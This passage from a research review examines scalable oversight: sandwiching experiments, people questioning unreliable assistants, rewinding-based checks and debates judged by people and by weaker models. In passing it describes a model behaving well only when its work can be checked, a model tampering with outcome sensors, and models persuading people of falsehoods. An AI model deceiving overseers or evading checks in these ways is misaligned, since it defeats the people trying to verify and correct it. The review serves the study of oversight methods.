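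One reply was that the owner could write just as good a contract after studying the relevant law for a year. Nobody does this because it would take too long, but iterated amplification might make that much thinking practical. Cotra gave the example of choosing a house by sending copies of oneself to every neighbourhood, each to look into one thing, such as safety or prices. This works for house-hunting because the pieces are separate and easy to compare, but it is less clear that it works for contracts, where one clause can change the meaning of another. Still, a rater can ask a chatbot thousands of questions, which no client could afford to do with a lawyer.

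Yudkowsky wanted researchers to find where a model like GPT-3 stores its medical knowledge and get it to use that knowledge, instead of applying outside pressure to a system they don't understand. Evan Hubinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, feared that most of the work on a medical chatbot would be engineering specific to medicine, and preferred to ask directly how to get models to tell people everything they know. Cotra replied that a project on honesty would tend to drift to lies that people can easily spot, and so miss the cases in which the model knows more than they do. Hubinger found this persuasive but still expected "a lot of useless product engineering". Testing the same method in several unrelated fields, as Cotra wanted, would help to show whether a good result came from the engineering or the method.

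The most serious objection is that a model might behave well only when someone can check its work. Such a model could pass every sandwiching test, because experts check the results. Cotra admitted that the proposed projects were not designed to catch this, but replied that milder versions of the behaviour would probably appear first in weaker models, where researchers could study them, and that most other research at the time didn't address the problem either. Cotra also thought that a significant share of the danger came from more ordinary failures of supervision, which sandwiching can address. This is a fair defence of doing the experiments, but it doesn't support the assumption that a system will behave the same way when nobody can check it. Debate doesn't solve this problem, because assigning a debater a wrong answer to defend tests whether people can resist deception, not whether a model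 would deceive them unprompted.

### When the model is better than the expert

Sandwiching also assumes that the experts know better than the model, and in some fields they no longer do. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, got 49 of them right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the specialists' own solutions.

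When a sandwiching experiment uses experts' answers as the answer key, non-experts who get the right answer from the model are marked wrong wherever the experts are mistaken. If the experts are wrong about one question in ten, a perfect method can score only 90%, and a method that reproduces the experts' mistakes can score higher. The closer the non-experts get to the experts' accuracy, the more the result depends on errors in the answer key.

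These errors are common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six benchmarks. Of the 308 errors that the physicists traced to a source, 194 came from faulty questions or reference answers, 95 from faulty grading and only 19 from the model. On four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only questions that the model had failed every time, so they couldn't find cases in which a wrong answer matched a wrong key.

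Physicists can settle a disagreement with a model by redoing the calculation, but disagreements are harder to settle in fields that rely on judgement. If a paediatrician changes their mind after reading the model's argument, it may be because the model was right or because its argument was persuasive. An expert who reconsiders in this way is no longer an independent check on the model.

Researchers could keep using sandwiching with weaker models, though the results would then say less about the strongest ones. Cotra suggested three other options for when models pass the best humans, using the example of a model that picks stocks:

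- Give both groups AI help, and see whether ordinary people and hedge fund analysts end up training similar models. If the help is good enough, it should matter little who receives it.
- Train another model on what the stocks actually did over the following year, and use it as the standard.
- Examine the inside of the model to see whether its decisions have good reasons behind them.

It is encouraging if the two groups end up with similar models, but both could have accepted the same mistake. Real outcomes are a better standard when they arrive soon enough and a bad outcome would not cause serious harm. Cotra worried about relying on outcomes for very capable systems because those systems might interfere with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes.

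Another option is to ask specialists only to identify wrong answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* estimates a model's accuracy from these judgments. Suppose each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the model picks the ruled-out option 5% of the time, it is probably wrong about 15% of the time. This requires that the options include the right answer and that the specialists reliably rule out only wrong ones.

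In mathematics, a computer can often take the expert's place. If a model writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm that every step follows from the ones before. The overseer doesn't have to understand the proof or trust the system that wrote it. When AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI published a formal proof along with the paper. For such problems, it no longer matters much whether the model is more capable than every mathematician.

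Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. One physics question that Ansari and colleagues examined, about the energy of a magnetic system, did not specify which of two standard conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, and a proof checker would accept a correct derivation under either. Only a physicist would notice the ambiguity, although noticing it is usually much easier than solving the question.

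Proof checking helps little with the cough, because nobody can formally state what makes advice good for this particular baby. The same is true of much AI safety research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* separates crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones that have no clear standard of success. Deciding whether a system is safe involves fuzzy judgements about how far test results apply outside the test and how much separate pieces of evidence overlap. If ten tests share one mistaken assumption, they may provide little more evidence than a single test.

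*Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that people usually check conceptual research by thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak check. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a mistaken judgement. With a dangerous AI system, people might discover the mistake only after deployment.

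## People questioning an unreliable assistant

The first sandwiching experiment used one of the simplest oversight methods. People chatted with an assistant they knew to be unreliable, asked it whatever they liked and decided what to believe. Bowman and colleagues chose this method as an obvious starting point and did not expect it to be the best one.

### Two hard tests

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which Anthropic had trained with human feedback to be helpful. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. One group worked on MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other worked on QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words. A story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes.

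Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant saw a question only if the participant typed it in. A reset button cleared the conversation, so participants could ask again without earlier answers influencing the new ones. Participants also rated their confidence in every answer on a five-step scale.

The results cover four of the five people in each group:

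| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Best result for the model alone | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts | 90% (estimate) | 93.5% |

The 90% is an estimate of how a committee of experts would do on MMLU, not a measured score. The QuALITY figure comes from people who had no time limit.

With the assistant, people closed about 55% of the gap between their own accuracy and the experts' on MMLU (18.2 of 32.8 points) and about 63% on QuALITY (28.2 of 44.9). But a developer who already has the model could simply use its answers. Measured from the best result for the model alone, the shares fall to about 40% and 37%. (Researchers later used a similar measure for models trained on weak labels.)

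That model baseline was fairly hard to beat. The researchers sampled 20 chains of reasoning per question and kept the one a reward model scored highest, and for MMLU they also showed the model five solved questions. The model scored 57.2% on MMLU and 59.2% on QuALITY when asked only for the answer. The lead of about ten points over the better baseline is therefore encouraging, though with only 100 questions per condition, the choice of questions could easily shift it by a few points.

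### What worked

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the assistant on single facts and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially its arithmetic. They found it useful to ask for definitions before asking for an answer. In one question, a landowner sold land on condition that later owners build only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres, and the participant had to give the legal name for such a condition. The participant asked the assistant to define negative and affirmative covenants, then asked which term fitted the condition. The participant then reset the conversation and asked the whole question. The assistant correctly chose "negative covenant" both times. Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation after each, to see whether the assistant contradicted itself.

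An assistant that makes the same mistake every time passes this test. One participant asked about a 1939 experiment on leadership, and in two separate conversations the assistant denied that authoritarian leaders had got the most work out of people. Bowman and colleagues present this as an example of misleading arguments, although the printed transcript marks the participant's final answer as correct, presumably by mistake.

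On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant's answers against the story. They asked it to quote the passage that contained the answer and then searched the text for the quotation. Even a paraphrase often included a searchable detail, such as a "radium gun". This worked better for facts than for interpretation. When participants asked about a story's message, the assistant was more likely to make things up.

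### Confident and wrong

People were much worse at judging whether their answers were right. With the assistant, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. This brought their confidence close to their accuracy on QuALITY, but on MMLU they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

Bowman and colleagues also combined the four people's answers to each question in a vote weighted by confidence. The combined answers were right 78% of the time on MMLU and 86% on QuALITY. The vote reached the maximum possible confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions and 89 of the QuALITY questions, but those answers were right only 81% and 88% of the time.

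Training only on verdicts that raters are confident about, as Ansh suggested, would have helped little here. Keeping only the maximum-confidence answers would have cut the share of wrong labels from 22% to 19% on MMLU and from 14% to 12% on QuALITY. The third part of the central assumption, that the judge can tell when it has succeeded, therefore largely failed in this experiment, even though the assistant's help clearly improved people's answers.

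It failed even though participants had the advantage of seeing the correct answer after every question, a departure from the sandwiching design. The researchers allowed this so that participants would try more strategies. Seeing the answers probably did little to raise scores, since accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

Another departure was to leave out the best person in each group. Working alone, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on timed QuALITY, both above the model's best results. Leaving them out is reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, since the model was not more capable than they were, but it makes it harder to notice people whom the assistant does not help. With them included, the averages for people working alone would have been about 63% on MMLU and 57% on timed QuALITY.

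The researchers also did not train the model on the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have learned the remaining mistakes, some of which came from the assistant.

### Judging the assistant or just filling gaps

A person can outperform a model without being able to judge its answers, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest that this explains some of the gain on MMLU. They reanalysed the transcripts and found that participants sent the assistant an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. According to the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), accuracy in the original experiment was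 highest when people did not consult the assistant.

This doesn't prove that questioning the assistant was useless, because people probably ask more when a question is hard. But a rough calculation supports the explanation. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. If they accept the model's first answer to the other 57%, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76, close to the actual score of 75.4%.

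The close match is partly luck, since the model is probably less accurate on questions that people find hard. Still, a gain of this size is possible even if nobody catches a single mistake by the model. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, nearly five points below the actual score, and the transcripts show no link between the number of messages and accuracy. People could check the assistant's answers against the story, which may explain the difference.

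If people mostly filled gaps in the model's knowledge, the method will get worse as models improve, because a model that knows everything its overseer knows has no gaps the overseer can fill.

### Two studies in which help gave no overall advantage

Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions on subjects most people know very little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options.

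In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model had got exactly three of the four right when asked directly beforehand. The instructions suggested tactics that had seemed to work for earlier participants, such as asking about specific facts and using the reset button. People scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

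Each of the 192 people had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. But people gave roughly 100 wrong answers to the 576 questions that the model had got right, so rejecting the model's advice lost them more correct answers than it gained.

Some participants questioned the model skilfully. In 40 of the 72 successes, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer from several replies. Those 40 are about a fifth of the cases in which the model had been wrong. In another 20 successes, the model gave the right answer this time.

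Half the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They were less inclined to follow the model and more accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the analysis found no significant benefit from the arguments.

People had much more time in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 a question. They read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes searching the web without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. For one Lojban translation, one of these questions was whether each of two similar verbs meant "cry" or "scream". A separate group of ten people searched the web without seeing any AI answer.

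| Source of the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and web search | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer, web search and research questions | 73% |
| People with web search only | 73% |

The study was large enough to detect an improvement of about eight percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit, but the averages showed none. Among the first 67 participants, the research questions lowered accuracy from 74% to 72%. There was no such difference among the remaining 39, who also earned $15 for each correct answer.

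Scores varied widely among the people without AI. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. Recchia and colleagues tried to teach a model what the best two had done. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of these people's searches, had it write imaginary searches of the same kind for new questions, and gave those to GPT-4o to help it answer. It did no better than when they asked it the question alone. The attempt was small, but it suggests that a developer can't count on good oversight producing a useful training signal.

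### Why more research made people surer of wrong answers

After searching the web, people in both main groups became more confident on average in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Participants had read that the AI was right most of the time, and many took a failure to find evidence against its answer as evidence for it. One wrote about a wrong answer, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

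Confirming part of an explanation is often weak evidence for its conclusion. Suppose a right answer comes with six true claims, and a wrong answer comes with five true claims and one false one. Someone who is 75% confident in the answer checks one claim at random and finds it true. Their confidence should rise only to about 78%, because a wrong answer would pass the same check five times out of six. If they take each confirmed detail as support for the whole answer, they will soon become far too sure.

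The AI's research questions did not direct people to the mistakes reliably enough. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. Better suggestions might have worked, so the result is evidence against this kind of help more than against AI help in general. Recchia and colleagues write that their findings are little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly.

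Their baseline is useful for judging other methods, though. They compare help with open consultancy, in which a single system argues for the answer it chose itself. They knew of no published test in which a method with human judges had beaten a leading model used this way. Beating an unaided person is much easier, as the first study showed.

### When the missing information is the person's own

When a task depends on what people want, they know something that the model doesn't. In the website experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a system asks the person structured questions before it writes a requirements document. The person is a poor judge of software but knows best what they want.

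Besides simulating users, the researchers hired one non-expert to work through ten cases with GPT-5. The documents met more of the requirements as this person answered more questions. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 built websites from the documents and judged the results. The websites met 34% of the requirements when the system had asked no questions and 66% when it had asked its structured questions.

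Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. In one version, the only reward came from the simulated user, and the model lost points whenever the user answered "don't care". This training raised the share of requirements met from 52.7% to 53.6%. It had covered only two of the document's five parts, and on the other three the average share fell from 50.0% to 48.7%, although it rose slightly when GPT-5 wrote the documents. A second version added a reward from an evaluator that knew the hidden requirements, and the overall share rose to 55.9%. That reward doesn't fit sandwiching, which keeps experts out of training, because the evaluator fills the expert's role.

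These results show that closed questions can help people say what they want, but they give less evidence about whether people can tell when a model is wrong about the world. In the cough example, such questions might reveal that the baby has been breathing fast, which only the parent can report, but the parent would still have to trust the chatbot on how fast is too fast.

### When questioning one model can be reliable

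People in these experiments asked whatever seemed useful and stopped when they felt sure. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what a person would have to do to get a guarantee. In its running example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule written by a model has any conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap, draws one at random, and checks it against the original records. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

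Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest probability that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q), whatever the model answers. The person multiplies these bounds together across successive checks and accepts the claim once the product falls below the error rate they will tolerate.

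Random checks are a poor way to find one isolated error. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a single conflict, q is 0.99. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly and will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a bad schedule, they need more than 300 passed random checks. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the conflict about 1% of the time, if the organiser's mistakes are independent.

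Asking more questions makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a correct one, because any mistake they make can end in rejection. For example, an organiser who makes one mistake in a thousand checks is guaranteed only about a 74% chance of accepting a correct schedule after 300 checks.

Random checks work much better when any error shows up in many places. A standard test for checking the product of two large tables of numbers (matrices) catches a wrong result at least half the time, wherever the mistake is. In a worked example with assumed error rates for the person, five such tests leave at most a 3.3% chance of accepting a wrong result, compared with up to 6.2% for redoing the whole multiplication by hand, where the person is more likely to make a mistake.

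Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, extend this idea to conclusions that rest on many small judgements. They call a computation robust if changing a small share of those judgements would not change the result. A wrong result must then rest on many wrong judgements, so a random sample will probably include one. For instance, if at least 10% of the judgements must be wrong, 29 random checks, performed correctly, would miss all the wrong ones less than 5% of the time.

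The model might still adjust its answers to suit the questions. To prevent this, the overseer saves the model's state once the model has worked out all its judgements, asks about one of them, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so its answers can't depend on them. Participants in the 2022 experiment did something similar with the reset button, but they had no guarantee that their questions would expose an error. Unlike debate, this method doesn't require a second, honest system.

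Guan and colleagues tested the method on computations that call an image classifier up to 67 million times. The overseer typically had to call it only about 76 times. The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the reset does not erase. It also doesn't cover conclusions that depend on one crucial fact, as advice about a baby's cough often does.

Nobody has yet measured how reliably people would perform such checks on a model's claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports simulations in which one language model questions another, without the checks that the theory needs. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. When Haiku accepted an answer that Sonnet had never changed, the answer was right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% in the other cases. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a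 wrong answer to a smaller model as convincingly as it could, Haiku accepted only 9% of these answers.

On 513 questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 25% of the right ones, so its acceptance no longer indicated that an answer was right. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and questioned only the ones it partly understood. A more capable pair, GPT-5.5 questioned by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 73% of the right first answers, but it also accepted 37% of the wrong ones.

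## Debates judged by people

In a debate, each debater has an opponent with a reason to point out their mistakes, whereas someone who questions a single assistant has to find its mistakes alone. Researchers have mostly tested this with QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The debaters know the story, while the judge sees little or none of it.

### Two early failures

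In the first two trials, the arguments didn't help. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 experienced writers to read science-fiction stories and defend either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short extracts from the story. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between the two answers. They saw only the story in some rounds, the story and the extracts in others, and the story, extracts and arguments in others.

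On the largest group of questions, the workers got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% with the extracts, and 71.7% with both the extracts and the arguments. The order was the same on the other questions. So the extracts helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a later survey, 21 of 91 workers said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading.

The writers in this trial did not reply to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the rebuttals too. None of these differences was statistically significant.

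### Hiding the whole story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters read the story and defended the answers they had been given, one right and one wrong. Each could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was word for word. The judge could ask questions, and after each round gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which one person with twice the space argued for an answer picked at random. They also ran both formats with GPT-4 arguing instead of people. In total, they ran 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies,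 87 GPT-4 debates and 76 GPT-4 consultancies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, for all the debaters and consultants. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model without access to the story rated most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story. Debates lasted three rounds. In the main test, 21 people made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

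| Judge's accuracy | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 78% | 88% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 80% | 78% |
| No help | Not measured | Not measured | 60% |

Michael and colleagues had no group of judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%, so the judges started more or less from a guess. The 60% in the last column comes from a separate set of 24 questions. People who could read the story would probably answer between 89% and 100% of Khan and colleagues' questions correctly, so debate closed roughly 70% to 97% of the gap. Language models judging the same questions were less accurate than the human judges, scoring 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without help.

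The evidence from human debaters is weaker than the ten-point lead suggests. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancies months after the debates began. Debate showed no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person defended it.

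Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. When language models judged, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. Human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated. These results are encouraging for training because a developer can select for persuasiveness without knowing the right answers. But the debaters were chat models trained to be helpful and honest, and they often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer. That reluctance may partly explain the honest side's advantage, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

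### Retrieving evidence or reasoning about it

Michael and colleagues list three things that changed between the failures and the successes: the debates had no fixed length, the judge could ask questions, and the judge could no longer skim the story. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that the first two were less important. Their debates had a fixed length, and judges who only read the finished transcript were as accurate as judges who had asked questions along the way. Hiding the story is the most likely explanation for the successes, because a judge who can't look anything up gains a lot from each quotation.

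The comparison also changed, which matters at least as much. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped people who already had the extracts. The later trials compared a debate, including its quotations, with a consultancy or with nothing. Arguments quite possibly added little in the later trials too. When Khan and colleagues removed parts of the debate for a GPT-4 Turbo judge, the judge did worst with arguments alone and did better with quotations alone than with both. They didn't repeat this with people, but 81% of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

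Direct rebuttal may also matter less than hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a "double consultancy", in which the judge, here a language model, reads a separate case for each answer and neither side replies to the other. On hard questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time with a single consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On easy questions, it was right 82.2% of the time with two consultants and 82.5% with a debate.

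Still, debate helps judges by more than showing them extra text. Michael and colleagues' human debates revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% in their consultancies, yet the debates produced better verdicts. An opponent can quote the passage that a dishonest consultant would leave out. In 74% of the consultancies that Khan and colleagues' judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant. In debates, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was the honest side's poor choice of quotations (67% of errors). Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story doesn't refute it.

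These results depend on quotations that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Verified quotations may also be why Michael and colleagues saw no significant problem with obfuscated arguments, which had caused OpenAI's physics debates to fail.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges who already had opinions on the subject, unlike judges of an obscure science-fiction story. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims such as "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than proper surgical ones" at blocking the virus were true. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, with reference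 sources to cite, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Debate helped judges with mainstream views and sceptics about equally, raising the accuracy of each group by about seven points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate (63.4% to 55.9%) and sceptics somewhat more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%). The abstract reports a benefit from debate of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics because it compares final accuracy under debate with final accuracy under consultancy. The gap between those two figures therefore mainly reflects how differently the groups responded to consultants.

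When a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge abandoned it about half the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) likewise found that language models were as persuasive for falsehoods as for truths when people began with little confidence. Falsehoods were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Without someone to refute the lies, these results give little support to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

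### How assigned answers flatter debate

In all these trials the researchers assigned consultants the wrong answer about half the time. This matches the odds in a debate between a right and a wrong answer, but it makes a consultant much less reliable than a good assistant. Michael and colleagues call this setup a "worst-case variant" of RLHF and acknowledge that a real assistant may be right more than half the time.

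Rahman and colleagues' detailed results show that judges' accuracy with a consultant depends heavily on how often the consultant is right. Across all subgroups combined, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one, or 60% overall. If the consultant had been right 90% of the time and judges had responded in the same way, they would have scored about 79%, compared with 70% for debate and 90% for simply copying the consultant. Under the same assumption, consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

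This calculation is rough. People might trust a reliable consultant more, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot than falsehoods it has been told to defend. Debaters who could choose their answers might also both choose the right one. Still, the calculation means that debate's advantage over a consultant with assigned answers is no reason to prefer debate to an assistant that gives its own answer. None of the trials with human judges described here included open consultancy, which would be the fairer test.

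The even split is more informative for training, because a reward has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues' judges accepted the consultant's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. In debates, the right answer won 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, a difference of 40 points. Rewarding a model for winning would therefore give it about twice as strong an incentive to be right under debate as under consultancy, at least with these judges.

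### People who start from a false belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about ten subjects in science and technology. The debaters' advantage over the judge was general knowledge and skill, rather than access to a text the judge could not see. Each of the 507 people in the study judged a single case.

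To measure prior beliefs, the researchers first asked each person to choose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The person then chose between two specific statements that matched the general ones. One was that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it gave up on the idea after exploratory research. After reading a three-round debate about the specific statements, the person chose between them again. About half the participants began with the false general belief, so the researchers could see whether debates corrected people more often than misled them.

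Among 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and 4% switched from right to wrong. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, because the debate group happened to start well below chance. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind before discussing them with others. With them included, accuracy rose ten points, from about 48% to 59%. The final scores of the original debate and consultancy groups differ by nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. An accuracy of 59% is also not very good, given that one side may have to defend an obviously false claim, such as that Concorde never carried passengers.

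The researchers also sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% if votes were weighted by confidence. Independent judges would do about as well, since three people who are each right 59% of the time produce a correct majority about 63% of the time. Voting didn't remove shared errors. When most of the group had started from the false general belief, the majority was right only 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4% before the debate. Discussing the case afterwards didn't improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

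**Models as judges.** Carro and colleagues put the same debates to language models. These are the results for several models that had not been given any belief to hold:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

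Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. The paper's title is right that people gained more from debate than most of the models did, but the larger models ended up far more accurate than the people. These models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it could improve their accuracy only a little.

The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Under these instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed. These results are hard to interpret, because a model told to believe something false may stick to it just to follow the instruction. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in groups of seven judges drawn from five different models, but groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

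### Which gaps debate can bridge

The central assumption is that the assistant has the answer and that its help favours the truth. In the QuALITY trials, the first part was true by design because the debaters could read the story. The trials support the second part well when the judge lacks facts that fit into a short quotation. The support is weaker for contested or unfamiliar facts, on which debate improved people's accuracy by seven to ten points but still left them wrong 30% to 40% of the time.

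Whether judges can tell when they are right similarly depends on the task. Khan and colleagues kept only the verdicts that judges reading transcripts gave with at least 75% confidence. This left 65% of the questions, and 94% of the remaining verdicts were right. At the same threshold, Carro and colleagues' judges were right 74% of the time, and raising the threshold to 85% increased their accuracy only to 75%.

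Even when the stories were hidden from them, Michael and colleagues' judges were sometimes overconfident, and were right in 88% of the human debates in which they were at least 95% sure. The scoring rule penalised confident mistakes and extra rounds, and a judge who answered "50–50" at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure they did worse on average with a consultant than if they had answered "50–50" at the start.

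None of these trials tested a judge who has all the relevant facts but can't follow the reasoning. Michael and colleagues also doubt that debaters could always use a few short claims to justify knowledge drawn from very many examples, such as an expert's intuition. If two systems debated the baby's cough, one could quote a medical guideline on when a three-month-old is breathing too fast, and the parent could count the breaths. But neither system could quote a passage to justify a paediatrician's sense, formed over thousands of examinations, that the baby looks well.

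## Debates judged by weaker models

Each trial with human judges covered one kind of question. When a weaker language model judges instead, as in artificial sandwiching, researchers can run thousands of debates on many kinds of question and train the debaters on the verdicts.

### Missing text and missing ability

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran the first broad test of this kind. The debaters were Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. The test used 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets. For three of the datasets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. For five others, which included school mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so it could differ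 from them only in ability. The ninth used images, so only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge it.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but the consultants had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Letting the judge answer alone is a more demanding comparison:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, same information |
|---|---|---|
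| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

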